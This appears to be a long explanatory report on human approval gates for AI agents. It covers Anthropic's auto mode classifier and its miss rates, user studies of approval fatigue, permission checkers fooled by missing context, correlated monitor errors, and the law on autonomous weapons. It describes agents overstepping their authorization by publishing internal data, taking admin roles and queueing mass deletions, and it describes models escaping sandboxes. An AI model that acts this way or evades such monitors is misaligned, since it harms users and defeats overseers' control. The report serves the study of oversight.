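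A second comparison is weaker because users choose whether to approve actions manually or use auto mode. Anthropic had a model grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an Anthropic article about its customers, describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who switches out of auto mode when he works on production infrastructure and checks each step by hand. If many users do this, manual sessions will offer more chances for serious harm, however carefully people review them.

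### How auto mode decides

Many actions in auto mode never reach the classifier. Anthropic says Claude Code first applies the user's rules, then allows read-only actions and edits to files in the project folder, with a few exceptions. It sends nearly everything else to the classifier, including most shell commands.

The classifier receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's actions. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, which might lead it to approve something it shouldn't. It also doesn't receive the contents of files and web pages the agent has read, which might include planted instructions.

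The classifier works in two stages. A quick first stage outputs only yes or no, and Anthropic tuned it to block uncertain cases. A second stage uses reasoning to review whatever the first flagged and can let it through. The table shows the error rates Anthropic reported at launch.

| Error | Test set | After the first stage | After both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless action blocked | 10,000 real actions by Anthropic staff's agents | 8.5% | 0.4% |
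| Dangerous action allowed | 52 real actions by overeager agents | 6.6% | 17% |
| Dangerous action allowed | 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms but roughly triples the misses. Anthropic accepted more misses so that the agent could keep working. The 17% figure comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

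In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had authorized the action. For example, a user asks the agent to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of code changes). The agent tries a force-push, which can overwrite the shared history of the code, and the classifier treats the user's request as permission. At launch, Anthropic had not found a fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

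Under the current consent rules, according to Anthropic, telling the agent "you can force-push" doesn't clear a block unless the user also names the branch. The approval then normally covers one action. This is a loose form of approval binding, though a language model judges whether the action matches the approval. A limit the user states in conversation, such as "don't push", also counts, but it can be lost when Claude Code condenses a long conversation. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for anything that needs a guarantee.

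When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives a reason and usually tries another way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. Auto mode resumes when the user approves the action. The classifier should never approve some actions, such as sending secrets outside the company. To do one of these, a user has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

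Anthropic later had Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attack the classifier with synthetic examples. After Anthropic gave the classifier more information about the environment it was protecting, its miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic had never seen some of those attacks, so the improvement didn't come only from patching known examples.

### Do people judge plans better than commands?

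Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users reject 39% of plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. This may be because people judge a few large decisions better than many small ones. Users see a plan before the work starts, when changing course is easy, and it describes the purpose as well as the steps. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) ranks abstract plans among the most informative things an agent can show for approval, and the raw one-line command among the least.

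But people can reject more often without judging better. The plan prompt's "No, keep planning" option lets users tell the agent what to change, and someone who picks it may only want different file names. Users who ask for a plan have also chosen to review one, whereas permission prompts interrupt people who are trying to do something else.

A plan also gives users more to object to than a single command does. Suppose a plan combines 16 decisions, and a user is as likely to object to each one as to an ordinary command, which is 3%. The chance of at least one objection is then 1 − 0.97¹⁶, or about 39%. Real plans vary and objections aren't independent, so the exact match is a coincidence, but the whole gap in objection rates between plans and commands could arise without users reviewing plans more carefully.

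Some evidence suggests that a sensible-looking plan can mislead people. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of a web-browsing agent, each with 12 people. When people accepted a wrong answer, they often explained that the agent had followed a "reasonable" process. They found fewer errors with a flowchart of the agent's process than with either of two other summaries of its work. A later display helped people find errors faster but barely changed their accuracy, and it made them more confident when they missed one.

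Those people were judging finished work, so the result may not carry over to plans. A fairer test would put the same dangerous step in a plan and in a permission prompt, then count how often people caught it in each. The 39% figure doesn't show how often people catch dangerous plans, because nobody has reported how many of the rejected plans were dangerous or how many dangerous plans users approved.

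A standing rule is an even larger decision, because it covers actions the agent hasn't yet proposed. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 35 people each choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which left most decisions to be made one action at a time. When prompted, they approved 133 of 199 actions that went beyond the task.

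### Experiments by other researchers

Yan's experiment also tested two other arrangements. In all, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The seven included buying a $25 airport lounge pass and reading private messages.

People who reviewed every action themselves blocked 59.6% of the unrequested ones. People who wrote rules blocked 97 of 245, or about 40%. In the third group, a model approved eight routine actions and passed the other ten to the person. Those ten included all seven unrequested actions, but people still approved the unrequested ones 46% of the time.

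Some of those approvals may have been reasonable. Most people approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, which they may have thought helpful. Only about a fifth of those who reviewed every action let the agent post publicly that the user was travelling.

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, studied 36 programmers working with a coding agent. In a third of the tasks, the agent wrote code with a hidden defect that passed the automatic checks. The programmers found and fixed the defect in 28 of those 71 tasks, or 39%. When they missed it, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five 79% of the time.

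They were more alert just after the agent had visibly failed. They caught the hidden defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came in the next task, but in only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The numbers are small, but the drop suggests that a visible failure may restore attention only briefly.

An agent that actively misleads its user is harder to catch. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, had 303 people do ordinary work with an agent that an attacker had compromised, and fewer than one in ten noticed. Technical experts did worse than others in some scenarios. The most effective warnings interrupted people and were easy to verify.

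The table sets these results beside Anthropic's test and the approval experiment by Hossain and colleagues.

| Experiment | What people had to catch | How often it came up | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A dangerous command | Once per session | 13.6% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | A hidden defect in code | 2 of 6 tasks | 39% |
| Hossain and colleagues, short description | An unsafe request | 6 of 12 requests | 45% |
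| Yan, approving every action | An action beyond the task | 7 of 18 actions | 59.6% |

The lowest share comes from the experiment in which the problem was rarest, and dangerous commands are probably even rarer in ordinary use. But the experiments also differed in their participants, tasks and displays, so we can't tell from the table how much rarity matters. Hossain and colleagues expect habit to become the main risk when violations are rare, and want future experiments to vary the frequency of violations.

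A classifier could screen out most harmless actions, so that dangerous ones are less rare among those a person reviews. Suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous, and a classifier flags 89% of the dangerous actions and 0.4% of the harmless ones. Out of 10,000 actions, it would flag about nine dangerous ones and 40 harmless ones. A person who reviewed only the flagged actions would see about 49 instead of 10,000, and nearly one in five would be dangerous. This should reduce fatigue, but the people in Yan's third group saw mostly problems and still approved many of them.

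Anthropic still advises people to review sensitive operations, although its testers caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands. Those testers were answering a stream of routine prompts, and someone who stops for one risky change may read it properly. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, programmers spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. The extra time may have helped them catch it, but programmers who found a defect also had to spend time fixing it.

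### When the request doesn't say what is allowed

Classifiers do much worse when a command looks ordinary but has the wrong target. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested the automatic permission checkers in the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code as the agents did maintenance work such as cancelling jobs, restarting services and deleting old files. Claude Code's checker approved 13 of 24 out-of-scope actions (54%), Codex's approved 78 of 84 (93%) and Qwen Code's approved 28 of 35 (80%). The checkers also blocked between 10% and 37% of the authorized actions.

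In one task, the user asks the agent to delete stale files from a range of experiments. The user may delete only their own files, but the request doesn't say so. The agent proposes deleting someone else's files, and the checker approves. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke only rules that weren't in the request or in anything the agent's tools had returned.

Stronger models didn't reliably help. When Yang and colleagues repeated the test, Codex's checker missed 77 of the 84 actions, and 82 with a stronger model. Claude Code's misses fell from 10 of 24 to one with a stronger model, but only because that model refused to do the second stage of the check, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block.

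Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request saying what the agent was allowed to change, for example only files in the development environment that belonged to a certain user and piece of software. They gave the same actions to the same checkers again.

| Checker | Out-of-scope actions approved, original request | With explicit rules | Authorized actions blocked, original request | With explicit rules |
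|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

(Claude Code's 67% differs from the earlier 54% because its checker gave different answers when it saw the same 24 actions again.)

Both kinds of error fell, which a change in caution alone could not have achieved. When each agent repeated 128 maintenance tasks with the explicit rules, none proposed an out-of-scope action. This is better than catching such actions at the approval step, and it suggests that many agents overstep because nobody has told them their limits.

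Yang and colleagues took the rules in this experiment from the benchmark's answers, so the rules were complete and correct. A real user would have to think of them in advance, and the people in Yan's experiment mostly avoided committing themselves. The benchmark's requests are also deliberately ambiguous, so the high miss rates don't describe everyday use. They are compatible with Anthropic's 89%, which came from clearly dangerous commands.

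Codex's checker sometimes correctly rated an action as poorly authorized but approved it anyway. In one run with explicit rules, it rated 30 out-of-scope actions as poorly authorized but only medium in risk, and approved 16 of them. In 15 of those cases, its stated reasons included that the action was reversible or limited in scale.

Hiding information from a checker can also lead it to approve actions it should block. A command to cancel a job may contain only the job's number, while the owner's name appears in an earlier search result. In a common test setup with explicit rules, checkers approved 60% of out-of-scope cancellations when they couldn't see such results and 4% when they could. Claude Code's checker normally can't see them, because an attacker might plant instructions in them.

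### Is the classifier a separate authority?

A program outside the agent enforces the classifier's answer, but the classifier's judgment may be less independent of the agent. By default the classifier is Claude Sonnet 5, which comes from the same company as the agent's model, and if Sonnet 5 is unavailable, Claude Code may use the session's own model.

A model may judge its own actions too leniently. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) asked models to rate an action either in a fresh conversation or as a follow-up to having taken it. The models often rated the same action as safer in the follow-up. In one setting, they were five times as likely to approve a code change that followed planted instructions when they rated it in the follow-up. Telling a model that it had written the code made little difference alone, so the bias seems to come mostly from the structure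 of the conversation. Auto mode uses a separate classifier that doesn't see the agent's explanations, which should avoid much of the bias.

A fresh conversation doesn't help if both models lack the same knowledge. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. Using another company's model may help a little. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), the problems found by two reviews overlapped by 52% when the same model did both, and by 37% to 46% when different models did them. But *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) reports that choosing models from different families makes their errors less correlated but doesn't remove their shared blind spot.

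Giving monitors different evidence may prevent more shared errors than using different models. Zanolini (2026), in *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors*, found that false documents misled only the monitors that read them. The paper recommends the usual remedy for common-cause errors, which is to give monitors separate sources and add a rule-based program that persuasive text cannot influence.

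Unlike someone who holds a launch code, the classifier mostly tries to work out whether the user has already given permission. In the file-deletion task, the user hadn't said whose files the agent could delete, so the classifier had no decision to find. The user could have decided on the spot, but only if the prompt had shown who owned the files.

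## What do laws, military policy and company rules require?

Most users of a coding agent are free to let a classifier approve the agent's actions, because the main rules on AI don't cover their work. Some rules require a person's permission before a machine acts, but they apply to narrow cases or let someone permit a whole class of actions at once.

| Rule | Does it require a distinct authorization? | Who gives it | What enforces it |
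|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Only for some biometric identifications, from December 2027 | Two qualified people | Regulators, with fines |
| US Directive 3000.09 | Before developing and fielding some autonomous weapons, but not before each shot | Three senior officials | The Pentagon itself |
| Nuclear commitments | No, only a human decision | A national leader | Each government itself |
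| UN talks on autonomous weapons | Not so far | Nobody | Nothing |
| Developers' rules for their models | For some risky actions | The user or operator | Mainly training |
| Guidance for organizations | Recommended for high-impact actions | A responsible person, sometimes two | Nothing, unless a contract or regulator adopts it |

### Two people for a face match

The EU's AI Act classes some uses of AI, such as screening job applicants and deciding who gets credit, as high-risk. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. None of this requires anyone to approve an action beforehand. A company could probably comply by having someone watch the system and step in when it goes wrong, a job Hawley thinks people do very badly.

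Article 14(5) is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching a face on a street camera to a list of wanted people. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule creates an action gate, because the software picks out the person and the reviewers decide whether anyone may act on the match.

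Separate checks don't rule out a common-cause error, because both reviewers see the same photographs and a close resemblance may fool them both.

EU or national law can also waive the requirement for a second reviewer as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. These are the main settings where a wrong match could get someone arrested or turned away at a border.

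The EU AI Act's obligations for high-risk systems don't apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amending law called the Digital Omnibus moved the date to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives a date of August 2028 for a second group of high-risk systems, which are mostly parts of products that already have their own safety rules. Once the obligations apply, regulators will be able to fine companies up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

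Article 14 wouldn't normally apply to an agent that maintains a shop's database, because maintaining one isn't a listed high-risk use. The Act excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so it doesn't cover autonomous weapons.

### Permission to build an autonomous weapon

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets by itself after someone activates it. It defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one that is meant to engage only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

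Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it before the armed forces field it. Both groups include the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The officials must verify, among other things, that the design allows for human judgment and accounts for risks to people and objects that aren't targets. A substantial change to the weapon's algorithms, missions or targets requires a new review.

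The officials who give this permission don't choose the targets, so it is a distinct authorization. But it is a very broad mode gate, because they may approve a weapon years before anyone uses it, and the directive doesn't require separate approval for each shot.

The directive exempts some autonomous weapons from the senior review, including those that defend bases, ships and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, provided that they target only equipment and an operator can intervene. Patriot's automatic mode seems to fit this description, assuming that "equipment" includes an aircraft with people in it. If so, the directive exempts the kind of weapon that destroyed two friendly aircraft in 2003. The directive also excludes cyber capabilities, so a military version of the hacking agents that AISI tested wouldn't need approval under it. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review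 for other weapons if there is an urgent military need.

A defence that waits for permission may fire too late, which is a reasonable argument for the missile-defence exemption. The Department of Defense acknowledges this side of the always/never dilemma in its definition of failure. It says that minimizing failures means reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels, not achieving the lowest possible risk "by never engaging targets".

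Enforcement is mostly internal. The regional commanders who use the weapons are responsible for making sure that any use or modification that needs senior approval gets it first.

### What is an appropriate level of human judgment?

The directive's central requirement is that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't define what level is appropriate. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticized the Pentagon for keeping this wording from the 2012 version without clarifying it. Hawley has similarly complained that nobody defined the phrase "positive human control".

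The vagueness is deliberate. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* cites a 2016 American statement that the right level depends on where and how a weapon operates. A single rule would fit badly, because a ship's last defence against missiles might be useless if a person had to approve every shot, while a drone hunting vehicles near a town may well have time to wait for approval. But without a definition, it's hard for anyone outside the review to show that a weapon fails the test.

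Policy may also be all that keeps a person in the decision to attack. Just Security reports that some weapons can already operate fully autonomously, and that only doctrine and policy make them semi-autonomous. Its main example is the Altius drone, made by the American company Anduril. The drone can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself, but in a 2023 interview the company's chief executive said an operator makes the final decision to attack. If only a rule stops a drone from attacking without an operator, a new rule could remove that protection without any change to the drone.

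### When a drone loses contact with its operator

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), which the 2023 directive replaced, required designers of semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to make sure that a weapon with poor or lost communications didn't select and engage new targets by itself. If an enemy jammed the signal to an armed drone, for example, the drone could still attack a target that an authorized operator had already selected.

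The 2023 directive doesn't contain this rule. Designers now have a general duty to minimize failures, including those caused by jamming, rather than an explicit instruction to design against this particular one. The change is smaller than it looks, because a drone designed to choose its own targets when jammed has an autonomous mode and so needs the senior approvals unless an exemption applies. The 2012 version also allowed senior officials to approve weapons outside its standard rules.

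An approval can also become outdated while the drone is flying. Just Security describes a brigade that sends a swarm of drones to attack a particular formation of enemy tanks that a reconnaissance aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered. It isn't clear whether the drones may hunt for them one by one, or who would be responsible if they hit something else.

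This is a failure of approval binding, like the database that changed after the shop's manager approved the migration. The directive partly addresses the problem by requiring a weapon to stop or get further input from an operator if it can't complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended. But these limits don't establish whether a lone tank belonged to the original formation.

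The directive is also under revision. In mid-2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11* gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it and ordered yearly reviews after that. In July, Just Security described the update as pending. The deadline was October at the latest, so the Pentagon may already have changed the 2023 wording.

### Can a supplier hold one of the keys?

In February 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over the military's use of Claude. Anthropic wanted to rule out using it for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that current models were not reliable enough to select and attack targets without a person, though it accepted that such weapons might one day be important for national defence. The Pentagon wanted permission to use Claude for all lawful purposes. It said it had no wish to use the model for either purpose Anthropic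 opposed, but that a company shouldn't dictate how the military makes operational decisions.

Anthropic was in effect asking for a form of arming authority. It would never have chosen a target, but it could have withheld permission for a whole class of attacks. Such an arrangement is attractive because the supplier is outside the chain of command, whereas all the officials who review weapons under Directive 3000.09 work for the Pentagon. But a company has no democratic mandate to decide how a country defends itself, and it knows little about a particular battle. Commanders would also worry about depending on a weapon that its supplier might restrict during a war, much as General Lemnitzer worried that locks could leave his troops disarmed.

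The dispute went to court, and the White House later sided with the Pentagon in its memorandum. According to Nguyen and Horowitz, in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, the memorandum requires agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit the government's use of their technology. It also makes the military chain of command, not outside regulators, accountable for how the armed forces use AI. A supplier can still refuse to sell to the government, but if it sells and keeps a veto over certain uses, it risks losing its contract.

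### Human control of nuclear weapons

Governments have made clearer promises about nuclear weapons. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration committed to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. Britain and France made a similar commitment the same year. In November 2024, President Biden and China's president, Xi Jinping, affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

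The American commitment is broader than the one with China because it covers the information that reaches the president as well as the decision. A president who relies on a false warning from a machine may start a war by mistake even if the decision is fully human.

None of these commitments requires a second person to agree, so an American president who chose a strike and ordered it alone would satisfy all of them. The commitments are also political promises, and no inspectors check whether governments keep them.

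### The talks in Geneva

International rules on other autonomous weapons are still at an early stage. The 128 member states of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons make decisions by consensus. Their review conference ended on 21 November 2026 without agreement to negotiate a binding treaty, as Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports. The members instead gave a group of government experts 2027 and 2028 to draw up an "instrument", and will decide afterwards whether it should be binding.

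*States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (Farge, 2026) reports that around 100 countries wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing humanitarian law already covers these weapons. Supporters of a treaty replied that the laws of war were not written with automated targeting in mind. Existing law limits whom a force may attack, however it selects its targets, but it has no specific rule requiring a person to approve a target that a machine has selected.

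Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text weakened during the week. A clear majority had at first backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By 2 a.m. on the last day, the draft said only that states would "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. Ninety minutes later, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions was gone. Løvold favours a treaty and calls the result a setback, while the conference's Swiss chairman called it a significant achievement after more than ten years of talks.

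The ICRC (2026), the Red Cross organization that promotes the laws of war, regretted the outcome. It wants binding rules that preserve "meaningful human control" over the use of force. That phrase is about as vague as "appropriate levels of human judgment". A treaty could use it without settling whether a person must approve each target or only has to switch the weapon on.

Any member of the convention can block a binding protocol when the experts finish their work. Farge reports that some observers and former military officials want states to be ready to start a new process outside the convention. That would avoid the veto, but the treaty would bind only the countries that joined it, and the large arms producers that opposed binding rules in Geneva would probably stay out.

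### What developers tell their models

Developers' own rules are more relevant to ordinary agents, because they apply whatever the agent is doing. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic wants Claude to have. The January 2026 version gives top priority to not undermining appropriate human oversight of AI. For example, Claude shouldn't resist if someone with the proper authority tells it to stop, even if it is confident that it is right. This rules out defeating a gate but doesn't specify when the model should ask for permission.

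Other parts of the constitution deal with permission. Claude should be especially careful before a destructive action, since that is when waiting for a person is most likely to be worth the delay. It should also check important approvals against other information, particularly when the action can't be undone.

The constitution also covers approvals relayed by another agent. Suppose a second agent, which has no authority to approve the database migration, tells Claude that the shop's manager has approved it. Claude should treat the message as a report that the manager approved the migration, not as the approval itself. Otherwise, an agent could get an action approved just by saying that a person had agreed.

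Askell and colleagues generally prefer good judgment to strict rules, because rules can't anticipate every situation. But they accept that rules are more predictable and make a model harder to manipulate. They think rules make most sense when mistakes would do serious harm. By that standard, deleting a production database seems a good candidate for a strict rule.

OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, has said since 2025 that an agent should act within an agreed "scope of autonomy". The scope can specify which smaller goals the agent may pursue, what side effects are acceptable, such as spending money or disclosing data, and when it must stop and ask. It must also include a time limit or another condition that ends the agent's work unless an authorized user renews it. The scope is therefore a mode gate that closes by itself, unlike the "don't ask again" option in Claude Code.

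Both companies rely mainly on training to make their models follow these documents, although controls outside the model can also block actions in their products. Askell and colleagues say that Claude's behaviour may not always match the constitution, and that some specialized models don't fully fit it. Models from both companies overstepped their authorization in the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, which is a good reason not to rely on either document alone to prevent unauthorized actions.

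### Guidance for organizations

An organization that deploys AI agents mostly has to decide for itself which actions need a person's approval. The World Economic Forum's 2025 guidance on AI agents sensibly recommends stronger oversight for agents with more autonomy and authority to act, but it leaves that decision to the organization.

In January 2026, Singapore's government published a voluntary framework for AI agents. It asks organizations to define checkpoints where a human must approve an action, such as permanently deleting data or making a payment. It also recommends checking whether the approvers still do the job properly, since people can come to trust a system too much.

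The clearest description of a distinct authorization is in a catalogue of security controls that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published before today's agents existed. Under one control, dual authorization, a system won't carry out certain commands until two authorized people approve them. An organization could apply this control to an agent's commands as easily as to an employee's. NIST suggests rotating the approvers so that they are less likely to collude, and advises organizations to consider the risks of requiring two approvals when public safety depends on an immediate response. NIST leaves dual authorization out of its standard sets of controls, even the one for high-impact systems, so an organization has to choose to add it.

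## Should AI agents need separate human authorization for higher-consequence modes?

Few rules govern whether the online shop's agent needs a person's permission to change the production database, so the shop has to decide. It could withhold the production password from the agent until a migration is due. The manager would then open a production mode for an hour, and the agent would get a password that expired after that hour. Alternatively, the manager could approve each consequential action separately, leave most of the reviewing to a classifier, or forbid the agent to change production at all.

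Most people in this debate would combine several of these, so they disagree mainly about which one to rely on.

### The case against fully autonomous agents

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) argues that the more control people give an agent, the greater the risk to people. It describes five levels of agent. At the first, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the second, the model chooses between paths in the program. At the third, it chooses which tool to use and how, and at the fourth, which step comes next and when to stop. At the fifth, it can write and run its own code "beyond predefined constraints". This is the only level the paper opposes building.

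Below that level, developers control the code an agent can use and can, for example, block it from contacting outsiders. But an agent that writes its own code may create a way to do so that nobody foresaw. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that steps that seem safe separately may be harmful in combination. Their historical example is from 1980, when American computers falsely indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were approaching and bomber crews rushed to their stations. People discovered the error by comparing different warning systems.

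"Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed" reaches its conclusion by reasoned judgment rather than measurement, sorting published claims about agents under 14 values, such as safety and privacy. It finds no clear benefit in full autonomy, although it acknowledges that agents may become more helpful as their autonomy increases. It also considers the argument that fully autonomous AI could help with problems like climate change and hunger, but maintains that people should keep some control even over a system that capable.

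Today's coding agents routinely write and run code, so the argument now depends on what counts as a predefined constraint. An agent confined to a sandbox arguably stays below the top level, while the same agent with the sandbox off does not. The paper therefore gives good support for some gate at the edge of the sandbox, but it doesn't show what kind. In 1980 people caught the false alarm because they had a second source of evidence. An approver who sees only the agent's request has no second source.

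### A human should open each high-consequence mode

One argument for mode gates is that people can give proper attention to only a few decisions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accepts that people can't approve every action as agents carry out longer tasks. It recommends human decisions at defined points, chosen by how risky, reversible and sensitive an action is, with fewer approvals once an agent has proved reliable. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* gives a similar reason for letting users approve a whole plan. Users tune out repeated prompts, and the company finds that they mostly want to judge the overall strategy.

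A mode gate can also withhold the agent's credentials until someone grants them. Okta's *How to implement least privilege for AI agents* recommends giving an agent access when a task starts and revoking it when the task ends. Okta sells access-control software, but the idea has long been applied to human administrators. In one of Okta's designs, managers vet who is eligible for a powerful role and review the list regularly, for example every 90 days. An eligible administrator still has no access until a separate step temporarily activates the role.

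This protection doesn't depend on how carefully anyone reads a request. The PocketOS agent found a powerful token in an unrelated file. If the company had issued such tokens only for the length of a task, the agent probably wouldn't have found one.

The last argument is that a manager is easier to hold responsible for opening production mode at 14:00 for a named job than for clicking yes 300 times. *AgenticOS* (2026), a design for an operating system for agents, records who confirmed an action, what the confirmation covered and which version of the policy applied. But Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) warns that users may become "liability sponges", people who take the blame without the authority or resources to supervise the agent. A manager who opens a mode and then can't see or stop what the agent does in it is in that position.

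### A human should approve each consequential action

Someone who authorizes a mode in the morning can't see that the agent will pick up a wrong account number at noon. An action gate lets them check the actual payment before approving it. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026) recommends human approval for actions such as permanently blocking a bank account, restarting a safety-critical industrial process or sending sensitive information outside the organization. Only the organization can authorize such an operation, even when the agent initiates it.

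*PegasusAI Studio* (2026), a system for running scientific computing jobs, shows how to limit the number of prompts. Users can turn off confirmation for routine shell commands, but the agent still has to ask before it submits a job. (There is also an autopilot level at which the agent acts without confirmation, but it isn't the default.)

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) also support a check before each consequential step, and suggest that the agent offer several options instead of a single yes-or-no question. But they think that under present arrangements, people who only supervise an automated system gradually lose the skill and attention they need to correct it. They therefore recommend rotating reviewers, choosing reviewers who don't benefit from the output they approve, and planting known errors to measure how often reviewers catch them.

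Someone also has to decide which actions are consequential. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) had a language model label 125 mostly difficult actions while playing three kinds of reviewer. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 of them safe, and the cautious one only 45. Human reviewers could easily disagree as much. A mode gate has the same problem, since someone must decide which powers the mode includes.

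### Automated checks should replace most human review

According to the developer Simon Willison, Cat Wu of Anthropic said the risks in auto mode are "far lower than the average human reviewer" for the company's main concerns, such as planted instructions and leaked data. Her best evidence is the trial in which auto mode blocked 89% of dangerous commands, while testers caught 13.6%.

Anthropic also describes three actions by its own agents that the classifier stopped. One agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public site. Another was asked to set up read-only access to billing and chose a role with full administrative control. A third tried to stop processes across about two thousand groups of running programs and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of GPUs.

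Eric Brandwine, a security executive at Amazon, argues that people who repeatedly approve actions start well but soon do a poor job. He compares them to nurses who stop responding to false alarms, according to The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing*. He would hold whoever deployed an agent responsible for what it does, even if they didn't approve each step. Anthropic's researchers similarly wrote that requiring approval of every action would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits", as Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* reports.

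Amazon's practice is more mixed. According to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*, the company added senior-engineer reviews of AI-assisted changes after costly failures. This is compatible with Brandwine's view, because an engineer who reviews a finished change isn't answering a stream of prompts.

Willison distrusts AI-based defences against planted instructions because their behaviour isn't predictable. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that having one agent review another's actions is weaker than using two people, since agents trained on similar data probably share blind spots. In one commissioned test, none of 720 attacks with planted instructions succeeded against Claude models in auto mode. But only about 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with permission checks off, so the test is weak evidence of how much protection auto mode's classifier adds.

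### Fixed limits should make some actions impossible

Bhattarai and Vu argue from the history of computer security. Attackers have repeatedly exploited programs that confused data with commands, for instance by typing database instructions into a web form. Engineers dealt with this by designing programs to keep data and commands separate, rather than relying on programs to get better at recognizing suspicious text.

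A fixed limit doesn't need anyone's attention, and no argument can change it. It also protects the shop from its own manager, because an agent that has no way to delete backups can't delete them even if the manager approves. In *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026), the system first checks whether an action is forbidden, then whether it is automatically allowed, and asks a person only if it is neither, so no approval can override a prohibition.

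Anthropic calls sandboxing safe but laborious to maintain, because someone must configure each new capability. Sandboxes can also fail. Resilient Cyber describes tests in which leading models reliably escaped from sandboxes that had common configuration mistakes and succeeded in 40% of harder attempts.

Fixed limits work best for actions that an agent never needs to take. They are less useful for the address migration, which is sometimes the right action but would be disastrous at the wrong time.

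### An illustration with 500 actions a day

Turan compares a guard that asks a person about five actions a day with one that asks about 500. Turan's simulation assumes that the reviewer is perfect up to a set capacity, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further review until reliability reaches 20%. With a capacity of 25 reviews, asking about every action let 57% of the dangerous ones through, while asking about 64% of actions let 42% through. An attacker could exploit the reviewer's fatigue by burying one malicious action among harmless ones. Because the results depend on the assumed fatigue, they show only that asking more questions could make a system less safe.

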